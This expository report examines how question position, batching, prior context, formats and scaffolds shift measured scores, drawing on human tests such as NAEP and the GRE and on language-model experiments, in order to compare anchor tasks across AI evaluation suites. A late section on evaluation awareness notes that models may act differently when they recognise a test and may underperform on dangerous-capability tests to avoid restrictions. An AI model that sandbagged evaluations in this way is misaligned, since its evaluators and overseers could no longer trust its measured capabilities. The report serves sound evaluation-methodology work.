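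The rule need not be taken literally, though, because a measure can change without ruining the comparison if somebody measures the effect of the change. In 1986, ETS changed many things at once and had no equivalent students taking the old version that year. In 1984, when it introduced its new design, it had also tested other samples by the old methods to preserve the link with the 1970s. When NAEP updated its long-term trend assessment in 2004, it rearranged the booklets, removed "I don't know" as an answer and stopped using tape recordings to pace the students, all at once. But it ran the old and new procedures side by side and found that the results differed by only a few points, and the trend continued.

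Keeping an assessment the same doesn't guarantee a constant measure either. In 1994, when NAEP's trend assessment was essentially unchanged, analysts had to treat 3 of its 195 reading questions as new because they no longer functioned as they had. NAEP also dropped science from the trend assessment after 1999 because much of the material was seriously out of date. In a memo on maintaining trends, Ho writes that changing the measure weakens the evidence about progress, while keeping it weakens the evidence about what students are learning now.

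The literal rule is of limited use for anchor tasks in AI suites, because two developers' settings differ from the start and there is no original version to preserve. The 1988 experiment, which placed equivalent groups of test-takers in the two settings, is closer to what developers would need. NAEP's results also suggest running more than one model in both settings, since a correction based only on 13-year-olds would have had the wrong sign for the other age groups.

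## Experiments on question position in human tests

The 1988 NAEP experiment compared two complete versions of a test, so it could not isolate the effect of a question's position. Other researchers have moved questions to different positions within a test and compared the results. One series of these experiments followed an unexpected result in the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for US graduate schools. The GRE tried out new questions in an experimental fifth section that did not count towards the score. In October 1978, its analytical questions proved harder in live use than expected from the trials, but its verbal and quantitative questions did not.

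Swinton, Wild and Wallmark (1983), in *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types in the Graduate Record Examinations*, tested whether practice made new questions in the fifth section look easier than they were. Candidates had already answered questions of the same type by the time they reached that section, whereas in the live sections they met that type for the first time. An analyst can misjudge an anchor task's difficulty in the same way by estimating it in one setting and relying on that estimate in another.

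### The randomised position design

Suppose a test has two blocks of questions, X and Y. Half of the candidates, picked at random, answer X first, and the other half answer Y first. The two halves have about the same average ability and answer the same questions in X, so $\theta$ and $b$ in the Rasch formula are equal on average. Apart from chance, any difference between the halves in the log-odds of success on X is therefore the setting shift $s$.

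The design measures a net effect. If practice raises performance on a late block by 0.3 logits and tiredness lowers it by 0.2, the experiment shows only the combined gain of 0.1.

Experiments on question position can't fully separate position from context. Ong (2019) points out in *Are all cognitive items equally prone to position effects?* that a question can only move later if more questions come before it, so what precedes it changes too. Most experiments move whole blocks of questions, so the position effects they report may partly come from the particular questions in the earlier block.

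### The early record

Testing programmes first studied question order for practical reasons. Dorans and Leary reviewed the research in *The Effects of Item Rearrangement on Test Performance* (1982) because examiners wanted to give neighbouring candidates different orders to prevent copying. *Implications for Altering the Context in Which Test Items Appear* (Leary and Dorans, 1985) reviewed studies going back to the 1950s. Drawing on this later review, Ong reports that some early experiments found that question order changed total scores and others found no effect. Scores suffered most when a test with a fairly tight time limit began with its hardest questions and ended with its easiest.

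However, total scores are a poor way to detect position effects. When an examiner rearranges a test, moving some questions later moves others earlier. If each place further back makes a question harder by the same number of logits, the changes almost cancel in the total, even though individual questions have become easier or harder. A null result for total scores is therefore weak evidence that any ten questions chosen as anchors have kept the same difficulty.

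### Practice on the GRE

In April 1979 Swinton and colleagues took three editions of the GRE and placed analytical sections from each in the fifth section of the others. This made twelve versions, which about 17,000 candidates received in rotation.

"Analysis of explanations" questions became clearly easier with practice. Candidates answered an average of 2.4 more of the 40 questions correctly when they had already done another set of the same type. Since they got just under half right the first time, this is a shift of about 0.24 logits. On "logical diagrams", the gain was about 0.7 more correct answers out of 15. Scores on a mixed set of analytical and logical reasoning questions rose by less than 0.02 points per question, which the researchers considered too small to matter.

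The gain also depended on which edition came first. For analysis of explanations, it ranged from 0.7 to 4 questions, and the researchers suspected that a hard set gives better practice for an easy one than the reverse. They also warned that one edition's smaller gains might come from an imperfect adjustment for ability. If they are right about practice, a single correction for position would not work, because the shift would depend on how hard the earlier questions were.

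A further experiment in June 1980 gave almost the same result for analysis of explanations, a gain of 2.4 questions out of 38. Scores on most verbal and quantitative question types changed little. In October 1981 the GRE dropped both analysis of explanations and logical diagrams, partly because of these findings.

An extra quarter of a logit can affect a long series of tests. Dorans and Kingston (1982), in *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test*, recommend keeping shared questions in the same position in the old and new forms if their question type shows a position effect. They note that a bias too small to matter in one link can accumulate over a chain of links. For example, a bias of 0.05 logits in the same direction at each link would reach half a logit after ten links. *The Feasibility of Using Item Response Theory as a Psychometric Model*, which compared linking methods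 for the GRE, found that the method that relied on difficulties from earlier trials was sensitive to practice effects on analytical questions. Way, Meyers and Miller (2008), in *Item Position and Item Difficulty Change*, treat a change of location between trial and live use as a threat to invariance.

### Later questions become harder

In many other tests, a question is harder when it comes nearer the end. Ong moved blocks of questions among four places in two tests, taken by 1,028 and 1,092 undergraduates at a US university. The results had no serious consequences for the students. Each move one place later lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.065 logits on one test and 0.059 on the other. From the first place to the last, the drop was a little under 0.2 logits, enough to lower a success rate from 50% to about 45%.

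These figures are averages, and the effect varied between questions. Ong estimated that 95% of questions like those in the first test would change by between −0.190 and +0.06 logits per block, so a few would become slightly easier. Over three blocks, the standard deviation of the change across questions is roughly 0.2 logits. Averaging over ten anchors would reduce this variation to well under 0.1 logits, but it would not remove the average fall of almost 0.2 logits.

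### The order of subjects can reverse the effect

The NAEP anomaly raised the possibility that students answer a reading question differently after science than after more reading. Rose, Nagy and colleagues (2019) could examine this directly in *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models*. They analysed data from 1,598 students in German vocational training, who each answered about 31 questions from a pool of 339 in mathematics, science and reading. Every student took all three subjects in one of six possible orders, which the researchers assigned at random.

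Looking at position alone, they found that moving a question from first to last place cost 0.487 logits in science and 0.224 in reading. Mathematics questions were easiest in the middle of the test. When they took the order of subjects into account, the pattern changed:

| Subject | Place in the test | Subjects before it | Change from first place, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Second | Mathematics | −0.43 |
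| Reading | Second | Science | +0.30 |
| Mathematics | Second | Science | +0.42 |
| Mathematics | Second | Reading | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | Third | Science, then reading | +0.34 |
| Mathematics | Third | Reading, then science | −0.18 |

Reading questions were harder in second place than in first if they followed mathematics, and easier if they followed science. The difference between these two orders was about 0.7 logits, which would raise a success rate of 50% to 67%. Science questions were harder in second and third place than in first, by up to 0.56 logits. A question's exact place within a block of one subject made no detectable difference to its difficulty.

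This gap is the largest of several the researchers estimated, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller one. But the gap is more than seven times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't fit a simple explanation based on tiredness or practice, and they offer no other. Their experiment is a reason not to treat the average effect of position as a property of position itself. If the test had always put mathematics before reading, for example, an analyst would have concluded that students tire quickly.

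### Differences between questions and between people

Albano (2012), in *Multilevel Modeling of Item Position Effects*, gave each question its own slope, which is how much its difficulty changes for each place it moves later in the test, so the model allows some questions to become harder while others become easier or stay the same. He applied the model to a school reading test taken by over 90,000 students and to trial sections of the GRE taken by about 1,800 candidates.

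The effect of position seems to depend partly on question length. On both of Ong's tests, performance fell more on long questions than on short ones when they appeared later, and for a typical short question on the second test the effect was close to zero. Performance also fell more on easy questions than on hard ones. The number of answer options, the presence of a graphic and raters' estimates of the mental effort required made no detectable difference, although few questions had a graphic or an unusual number of options. On the GRE, the question types with the largest practice effects used the same fixed set of answers throughout, and one of them, analysis of explanations, also had complicated instructions. Quantitative comparisons also had fixed answers but showed no such gain.

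It is less clear whether question position affects some people more than others. Rose and colleagues found no such differences, but with about 31 answers per student they could probably have detected only large ones. Ong's review of earlier work describes several studies that did find differences. Debeer and Janssen (2013) reported that questions in a listening test and in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, became harder towards the end, and that the performance of able students fell less, whereas Weirich and colleagues (2017) found that it fell more. In a comparison of 65 countries, the relationship between ability and the effect of position was in opposite directions in high-performing and low-performing countries.

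These contradictions make it unwise to predict a person's position effect from ability, and the same caution applies to a language model's overall strength.

### Fatigue and anxiety

Researchers often attribute a fall in performance towards the end of a test to fatigue and a rise to practice. Ong found little direct evidence for either explanation, and quotes Debeer and Janssen's objection that both are tautological because they only rename the effect. To support either one, researchers would have to measure the supposed cause in each person and show that it predicts the size of the effect.

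Language models don't tire during a suite, because their parameters stay fixed. A model may still do worse in one long session, because it has to find the relevant details in far more text. The results could look like fatigue, but clearing the earlier text would help and a pause would not.

Anxiety is another proposed cause. In the late 1960s Munz and Smouse suggested that opening a test with hard questions might affect anxious students differently from calm ones. Two of their three experiments supported this, but other researchers mostly failed to reproduce the result. There is no good reason to expect a similar effect in a model. Earlier failures in a long session do remain in the model's context and could influence its later answers, but anxiety isn't needed to explain that.

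### Falling effort

The evidence for falling effort is better, though mixed. On Ong's second test, students who said their effort had declined lost 0.064 logits more per block than those who reported steady effort, but the first test showed no such difference. Weirich and colleagues also found larger position effects among students whose effort fell more, although falling effort did not fully explain the differences between students. Studies of computer-based tests found that students were more likely to answer a question too quickly to have read it when it came late in the test.

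Guessing would also explain why accuracy falls more on easy questions than on hard ones. A student who stops reading and picks answers at random will miss easy questions they would probably have got right, but loses little on hard ones they would probably have got wrong anyway. Ong offers this as one possible explanation but did not test it.

When each task starts in a fresh context, a model that tends to give up early, as one did in the joint testing exercise, has the same tendency whether the task is third or last. In one long session, a model could write shorter answers or skip checks after many tasks. An evaluator could check for this by comparing how many tokens and tool calls the model uses on the same task at different positions in the session.

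Effort can also depend on whether a section seems to count. Swinton and colleagues suggested that some GRE candidates recognised the half-length experimental sections and did not try hard on them. A model might similarly recognise a test and behave differently, but that risk depends on the task's surroundings rather than its place in a sequence.

### Time pressure

Time pressure can produce a position effect without any change in the candidate's ability or effort. This happened by accident in the June 1980 GRE experiment. The researchers split 50-minute sections in half to fit them into the 25-minute experimental section. A reading passage that had been third of four became the last of two, and more candidates ran out of time before finishing it. The success rate on each question fell by 5 to 6 percentage points on the affected version but hardly changed on the other.

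Vida, Bolsinova and Brinkhuis (2021) use position effects to measure time pressure in university exams with randomised question order, since students who run short of time should do worse on whichever questions come last.

A token budget shared by all tasks can have the same effect on a model, even when each task starts with a fresh context. Running all the tasks in one long session adds a second limit, because the context window can fill up before the budget runs out. The effect of either limit is easier to detect than falling effort, because the logs record which runs ended at a limit and which tasks the model never reached.

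### Learning the question type

The GRE experiments are good evidence that people can improve at an unfamiliar question type during a single test. Candidates had to read the instructions within the time limit, so part of the gain may have come from already knowing them the second time, and part from practice at the reasoning. Swinton and colleagues thought both contributed but could not separate the two effects.

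A model that starts each task afresh, without saved notes, gets no such practice. The evaluator can provide something similar by putting a worked example in the instructions, which would help the model equally wherever the task appeared.

A model that does many tasks in one long session might improve with practice, as test takers can, because language models can pick up a format or method from earlier text in their context (in-context learning). An agent might gain more than a GRE candidate, because a failed command usually returns an error message, while the candidate doesn't find out during the test which answers were right. If models resemble people here, doing similar tasks first would raise scores most on anchors with an unusual format or complicated instructions. The GRE results can only suggest this, since a model may already have seen thousands of examples of a format during training.

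### Carry-over from the previous subject

Whatever caused the reversals that Rose and colleagues found, a model could show a similar effect only if earlier tasks remain in its context or on its machine. If it did, correcting for position alone would work poorly, because results on two anchors at the same position could shift in opposite directions depending on the tasks before them.

Rose and colleagues warn that giving everyone the same question order leaves the position effect in place and makes it impossible to measure. If two developers each ran their suite in one session, in a fixed order, each would run the anchors after its own private tasks. The anchors could then become easier in one suite and harder in the other, and neither developer's results would show this.

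## Experiments that change what surrounds a task in a language model's prompt

Because a language model doesn't remember earlier attempts, researchers can give it the same question alone and then among other material. They can see which individual answers changed, and they don't need two equivalent groups of test-takers. Most of the experiments so far use short questions rather than long agent tasks like the break-in to the web server, so their numbers are only a rough guide to how much surrounding material would change results on a cyber anchor.

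### Several items in one prompt

In the batching experiment mentioned earlier, Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging whether social-media comments are harmful, grading students' short science answers, and predicting the star ratings of reviews. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. New batches changed 11–22% of decisions on two of the tasks, comments and science answers. On those tasks, renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4% of decisions, and random variation between reruns accounted for at most 2.1%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions in new batches.

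The models were often confident in both grades. One model gave "correct" a probability of 97% when it graded a student's answer alone. In a random batch, it graded the same answer as partly correct with a probability of almost 100%.

Most of the difference between two divisions came from the order of the neighbouring items and the item's own place in the batch. Which items shared the batch had a smaller effect. An item in first place was the most stable. When the researchers reordered only the other items, 4.0% of decisions changed for an item in first place, compared with about 10–12% in the other places they examined. When the model judges the first item, it has read all the others but has not yet written a verdict on any of them.

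Both the neighbouring texts and the model's earlier verdicts seem to affect its decisions. The researchers stopped the model just before it graded an item and replaced its earlier verdicts with those from another batch, which changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing the neighbouring texts instead changed 9–26%.

Cutting the batch from fifty items to five only slightly reduced the share of decisions that differed from single-item grading, from 12–23% to 9–16%. A majority vote over fifteen random batches still disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4–17.8% of decisions, so an evaluator cannot recover the single-item result by running more batches.

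*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) examines batching in literature screening, where researchers sort hundreds or thousands of studies into relevant and irrelevant ones before reviewing them. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini screened studies for five reviews, with either one study or 20 per prompt. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. In the four reviews with few relevant studies, Llama accepted more studies in batches than alone. In the fifth, where about half were relevant, its acceptance rate was 25 percentage points lower in batches. Llama may have compared the studies in each batch and accepted a moderate share of them, but one balanced review is weak evidence for that.

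These experiments involve judgement, and many of the items are borderline. Anchor tasks would be more like questions with a definite answer. Pan, Pei and colleagues (*REST*, 2025) put several questions from standard benchmarks into one prompt and tested 34 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each question appeared once in every position. The table gives some of their results, with the change converted to logits. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, MATH500 is harder, and AIME24 comes from a competition for strong US students.

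| Model | Benchmark | One question per prompt | Several per prompt | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 97.0% | 92.1% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME24 | 81.7% | 52.5% | −1.4 |
| o4-mini | AIME24 | 73.3% | 49.7% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIME24 | 76.7% | 26.6% | −2.2 |

DeepSeek-R1's loss on MATH500 is small in percentage points but equals one logit, twice the half-logit shift in the earlier examples. Quadrupling the output limit made almost no difference, so the models were not simply running out of space. They also answered questions near the start of the prompt more accurately than later ones.

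These models are all old now, but newer ones show the same weakness on some tasks. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five recent models two unrelated problems in one message. On 400 Olympiad-level maths problems, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score fell from 82.8% with one problem per message to 67.0% with two. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, the same model's score barely changed, from 89.6% to 89.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking lost about 10 points on each set.

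Order can matter even more when a model has to give one answer about a whole collection. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, asked fifteen models which of two labels was more common among 2,000 short items. Every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, was at least 40 percentage points more accurate with the best order of the same items than with the worst. Order should affect an anchor task less if the task has its own answer, because the model can overlook most of the other items and still get the anchor right.

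### Earlier tasks in the same conversation

An evaluator could also give the tasks one after another in a single conversation. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) placed 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each GPQA Diamond question. This conversation contained science questions with answers, questions from fields such as history and law, or ordinary chat. They tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini families, all now superseded.

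Gemini Flash had the largest loss. Its score fell from 47.6% with no earlier conversation to 12.8% after 64,000 tokens of questions from other fields, a relative drop of 73%. But in that condition the instruction on how to answer appeared only once, at the start. When the researchers repeated it just before the science question, the score was 43.8%.

The model probably scored 12.8% because the scoring software could not parse many of its answers. A loss of science knowledge alone should not lower the score much below 25%, which is about what random guessing among four options would achieve.

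Averaging the six models' published accuracies helps separate the effects of length and subject. The average was 46% with no earlier conversation.

| Earlier material | Position of the instruction | After 4,000 tokens | After 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Start only | 39% | 38% |
| Questions from other fields | Start only | 36% | 28% |
| Science questions | Start and just before the question | 44% | 44% |
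| Questions from other fields | Start and just before the question | 44% | 43% |
| Ordinary chat | Just before the question | 43% | 41% |

When the instruction was repeated, scores fell by a total of 2 to 3 points, or about 0.1 logits, and neither sixteen times as much text nor a change of subject made much difference. A change of subject lowered scores by 10 points after 64,000 tokens when the instruction appeared only at the start. A suite that repeats its instructions with every task would therefore avoid most of the loss, which depended on where the instruction was placed.

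*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) compared prompts that had the same number of earlier examples but differed in the type of example. Four models that can process images saw one, three or five solved examples, either of the same task as the target or of a different one. GPT-4.1-mini's score on an image task was 35% lower in relative terms after five text-only examples than after five that also included images. When the examples included images and the target task was text-only, the loss was only 4.5%. Switching to a different kind of reasoning caused no clear loss, and switching to a different answer format hurt only some models.

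These losses are measured against a conversation full of examples of the same task. Such examples can help a model, so part of the apparent harm may just be the absence of that help. For anchors, the distinction makes little practical difference. If A's suite puts three similar web-server tasks before the anchor and B's puts three decryption tasks there, the comparison is distorted whether the web-server tasks help or the decryption tasks harm.

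Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, reproduced this kind of carry-over in very small models trained from scratch on artificial maths problems, in which the models had to infer a formula from examples. The more examples of a linear formula came first, the worse the models predicted a quadratic one, and further quadratic examples reduced the error by less and less. The researchers don't claim that the numbers apply to large models, but their result shows that a model can carry over an earlier pattern without anything like tiredness or falling motivation.

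### Shorter reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues measured how many tokens each model used, which is where a model's equivalent of falling effort would show. Besides the two-problem prompts, they tested each model on the second problem of a conversation and on a problem that followed a long passage of Shakespeare.

Accuracy on the same question fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points, or about 0.2 logits, across the five models and two benchmarks when the question came second in a conversation. This is close to the average drop in the human tests with four blocks when a question moved from the first block to the last. The drops ranged from 0.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on maths to 8.4 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on science. Applying the same position correction to every result would therefore leave Kimi's science result too low and Gemini's maths result too high.

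The models also reasoned less in almost every case. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens in the second turn than when given the same questions alone, but its accuracy fell by less than a point, so much of its usual reasoning on these questions was evidently unnecessary. In a more detailed test of two other models, with Shakespeare as the added text, accuracy fell disproportionately on medium and hard problems, where extra checking is more likely to matter.

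With irrelevant text in the prompt, Qwen3-32B took almost as long as usual to reach its first candidate answer, but wrote much less after that, when it would normally check its work. To test whether the added text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of added text in the prompt. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The preceding reasoning was identical in each comparison, so the amount of irrelevant text must account for the difference. Changes to the prompt and additional training did little to prevent the shortening.

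The models do not seem to have been confused by the Shakespeare, since any response that mentioned it briefly described it as irrelevant and continued with the task. Irrelevant material that looks relevant can do a different kind of harm. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, 38 models answered 60 tasks with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy as much for models that reason by default as for models that cannot reason at length.

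### Formats and instructions

Early language models could be very sensitive to prompt layout. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median was 6.4.

Recent results on strong models show much smaller effects. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models questions from the US law-school admission test under three conditions: no special prompt, a prompt that cast the model as an expert, and a prompt that restricted the form of the answer. On 1,037 questions, no model's score differed significantly between conditions. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored between 97.8% and 98.0%.

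Scores so close to 100% make an effect hard to detect. The study treated two formats as equivalent for the strong models if their scores differed by no more than 2 percentage points. Near 98%, a drop of half a logit lowers the score by only 1.3 points, so this test could miss a shift that would matter on harder tasks.

On a harder task, format did matter for one strong model. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) presented 50 calculations about electricity networks in four formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was three times as large in its worst format as in its best, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's varied by less than half as much. Claude's error was largest in the format where Gemini's was smallest. A single fixed format would therefore favour one of the two models, but if each developer chose the best format for its own model, the models would receive the same calculation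 in different forms. With only 50 cases, the size of these differences is uncertain.

Many format effects have little to do with ability. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 outputs from four models on seven tasks and found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from whether the scoring software could extract an answer. Huang and Liu (2026) give an extreme example in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*. They allowed a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only 32 tokens to finish a maths problem. When the instruction let the model continue its working, none of 390 outputs contained a valid final answer. When the instruction asked for a single line with only the answer, 389 of 390 contained one the software could read.

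An evaluator can detect this kind of failure by counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If B's suite produces many unreadable answers on the anchor tasks and A's produces few, B's format is probably lowering the score of B's model.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

In another experiment, Huang and Liu gave Qwen3.5-4B four candidate answers to each of 97 maths problems, together with its own unfinished draft, and asked for the correct value. When they changed the order of the candidates, seven wrong answers became right and six right answers became wrong, so the total correct rose only from 56 to 57 even though 13 results had changed. Without the drafts, eight wrong answers became right and eight right answers became wrong, and the total stayed at 44.

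Xie and Alanwar give a formula for how much two equal scores can hide. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of items that the model gets wrong in two settings, and $e_{12}$ the share that it gets wrong in both. The share of items whose result changes is then

$$F = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12}$$

In Huang and Liu's experiment with drafts, the model got 41 problems wrong with the first order and 40 with the second. It got 34 of these wrong with both orders, so 13 results changed: 7 problems were wrong only with the first order and 6 only with the second. If a model gets 30% of items wrong in each of two settings, between 0% and 60% of its results could have changed.

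The same thing happened in the batching experiment. New batches changed many of the five smaller models' decisions, but a common measure of how well the models separate positive from negative cases stayed within 0.033 of its single-item value on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a statistical model in which each item has an underlying score and the decision depends on whether that score passes a threshold. If the surroundings account for 1% of the variation in these scores, they change about 4.5% of decisions when the threshold is in the middle of the range. If they account for 10%, they change about 14%. A context effect too weak to change overall accuracy much can therefore change many individual results.

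An overall score can improve even when most of the decisions that change become wrong. In one of the literature reviews that Hida and colleagues examined, batching raised Llama's score from 0.37 to 0.46 on a measure that heavily penalises missed studies, although 85 decisions went from correct to wrong and 29 from wrong to correct.

If each of the ten anchors behaved like one of Huang and Liu's 97 problems, reordering the candidates would change at least one result about three times in four. The number solved would typically rise or fall by about one, though the average change would be close to zero. A change of setting that published work found "makes no difference" to a large benchmark could therefore still alter the results on a small set of anchors.

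Some results would change on a rerun even if the setting stayed the same. An evaluator has to repeat the anchors in both the original and the altered setting to tell a context effect from this noise, as Xie and Alanwar did. Huang and Liu reduced the noise by having the model always choose the most probable next token, but they don't report a repeat with the original order, so chance may account for a few of their 13 changes.

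### Surroundings that reveal a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Most experiments measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a visible marker whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation. Adding a short statement to the instructions about whether the prompt was an evaluation strongly affected how often the marker appeared. This is good evidence that a few words of surrounding text can change whether a model treats a prompt as an evaluation. However, training created the link between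 recognition and behaviour in this model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how ordinary models behave when they recognise a test.

The evidence on ordinary models is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models state that they are in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A suite with artificial-looking surroundings may therefore give accurate results even if models easily recognise it as a test.

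The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 safety prompts and separated those in which the model thought it was taking a capability test from those in which it suspected a safety test. The model was more likely to comply when it thought it was taking a capability test.

Refusing a task can lower a model's capability score even if it could do the task. If a model refuses to break into the web server, the scoring software records a failure, just as it would if the model had tried and failed. A model might therefore attempt an anchor at A, where the surrounding tasks are obvious skill exercises, but refuse the same anchor at B, where the surrounding requests look suspicious. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, or by counting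 refusals separately.

Evidence on capability itself is scarce. The closest comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models. In one experiment, the researchers altered Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity to change how strongly it represented being in a test, and its accuracy on general questions fell modestly. But such changes can also damage performance directly, so the drop may have nothing to do with recognizing a test.

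No published experiment appears to measure how often a current frontier model succeeds at difficult capability tasks when only the surrounding signs that it is being tested are changed. The size of this effect on an anchor task is therefore unknown. Assuming it is zero would be wrong, especially for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model would have the clearest reason to underperform because a high score could bring restrictions.

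### Suites that run every task in a fresh context

By default, each task runs in a fresh context, which rules out effects from shared prompts and earlier turns as long as the runs can't reach one another through files or a network. The large losses in the multi-question experiments are therefore a reason to keep using fresh contexts, but they aren't evidence that ordinary suites have a serious position problem.

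Keeping the default of separate prompts need not cost much. Batching saves money mainly because the model reads the shared instructions once for many items. But many providers now store instructions that a user sends repeatedly and charge less for reading them again. Xie and Alanwar report that rereading costs at most a tenth of the normal price on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's most recent ones. In a batch of 25, the instructions cost 4% of their normal price per item, so separate prompts would add at most 6% of that price per item, plus the one-time cost of storing the instructions. The difference would be negligible for long cyber tasks, where the model's own work makes up most of the cost.

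A fresh context still contains the suite's standing instructions, which can differ in length between suites. Rodionov and colleagues found that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer text could shorten it by about half. They did not test useful text such as a tool manual, which might have a smaller effect or even help. But if suite B's instructions run to 16,000 tokens and suite A's to 500, the two models may not check their answers equally carefully.

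When the same long instructions precede every task in a suite, the estimated difficulty of the private tasks stays correct only if the instructions hurt performance equally on hard and easy tasks. In the experiments with several questions per prompt, DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing on school maths and 1.4 logits on competition problems. If long instructions act in a similar way, models would lose more on the anchors than on the private tasks in a suite whose private tasks are easier, as A's are in the running example. The anchors would then make A's private tasks look easier than they are.

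Formatting and signs of a test remain even when each anchor task is started afresh. The third party can fix an anchor's wording, the order of any answer options and the required form of the answer. It has less control over the instructions each developer puts before the anchor, or over whether the rest of the machine looks like a real company network. It can at least ask for separate results for each anchor, with refusals and unreadable answers marked, because a single total would hide changes that cancel out.

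Long agent tasks also create much of their own context. After a hundred commands, tens of thousands of tokens of output may follow the anchor's instructions, much as later turns followed the instruction that Hankache and colleagues placed only at the start of a conversation. A's scaffold might repeat the goal at every step, while B's states it only at the start.

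## Experiments that change the scaffold or tools

The scaffold determines most of what an agent reads during a long task, and researchers can replace it while keeping the model and tasks the same. Experiments that do this have found differences ranging from undetectable to 52 percentage points. Most use programming tasks, because several popular scaffolds can run the same model on the same software problems.

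### One agent task, step by step

A scaffold runs a loop in which it sends text to the model, carries out the action the model requests, adds the result to the text and sends everything again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three scaffolds that run this loop very differently: Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Suppose each ran the web-server task from the first section.

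1. *What the model sees first.* The scaffold puts its own instructions and the descriptions of its tools before the task. With one model, these took up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.
2. *Which actions it can take.* mini-SWE-agent has a single tool, which runs shell commands. Claude Code and OpenCode also have separate tools for reading and editing files.
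3. *What comes back.* The scaffold runs the command and returns its output. mini-SWE-agent keeps only the beginning and end of a long output, so the model would miss a password in the middle of a long web page. By default it also stops any command after 30 seconds, as Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which could interrupt a slow scan of the server.
4. *What stays in view.* Each request includes the history so far, which keeps growing. With two of the models, Claude Code and OpenCode shortened the history when it reached about 78,000 tokens. mini-SWE-agent never shortens it, and the run ends when the history no longer fits in the context window.
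5. *How the scaffold handles errors.* If a response hits the length limit before the model has finished, Claude Code tells the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't, and the run often ends there.
6. *When the run ends.* The model can stop by itself. Otherwise Liu and Han's runs ended at 300 steps or at a time limit. Scoring software then looks for the result, in this case the flag.

An adapter connects the scaffold to the benchmark. It passes the task to the scaffold and collects the result in the form the scoring software expects. A fault in the adapter can turn a correct solution into a recorded failure.

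### Large differences

Starace's pre-registered comparison used GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that reviews progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan before it can use any tools. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of about 1.4 logits.

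That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault at the model's provider. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them seems fair, since the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability. But the fault occurred when a web-fetching tool returned an error, so the excluded runs may have involved pages that were hard to reach, and the remaining runs may have been a little easier.

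The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, and Opus improved about equally over ReAct with each (by 1.20 and 1.29 logits, across easy and hard questions). But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 75% of the harder questions correctly with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86% with planner-then-executor. The loop alone may therefore change some models' scores by around ten percentage points, although chance could explain part of a gap on 86 questions.

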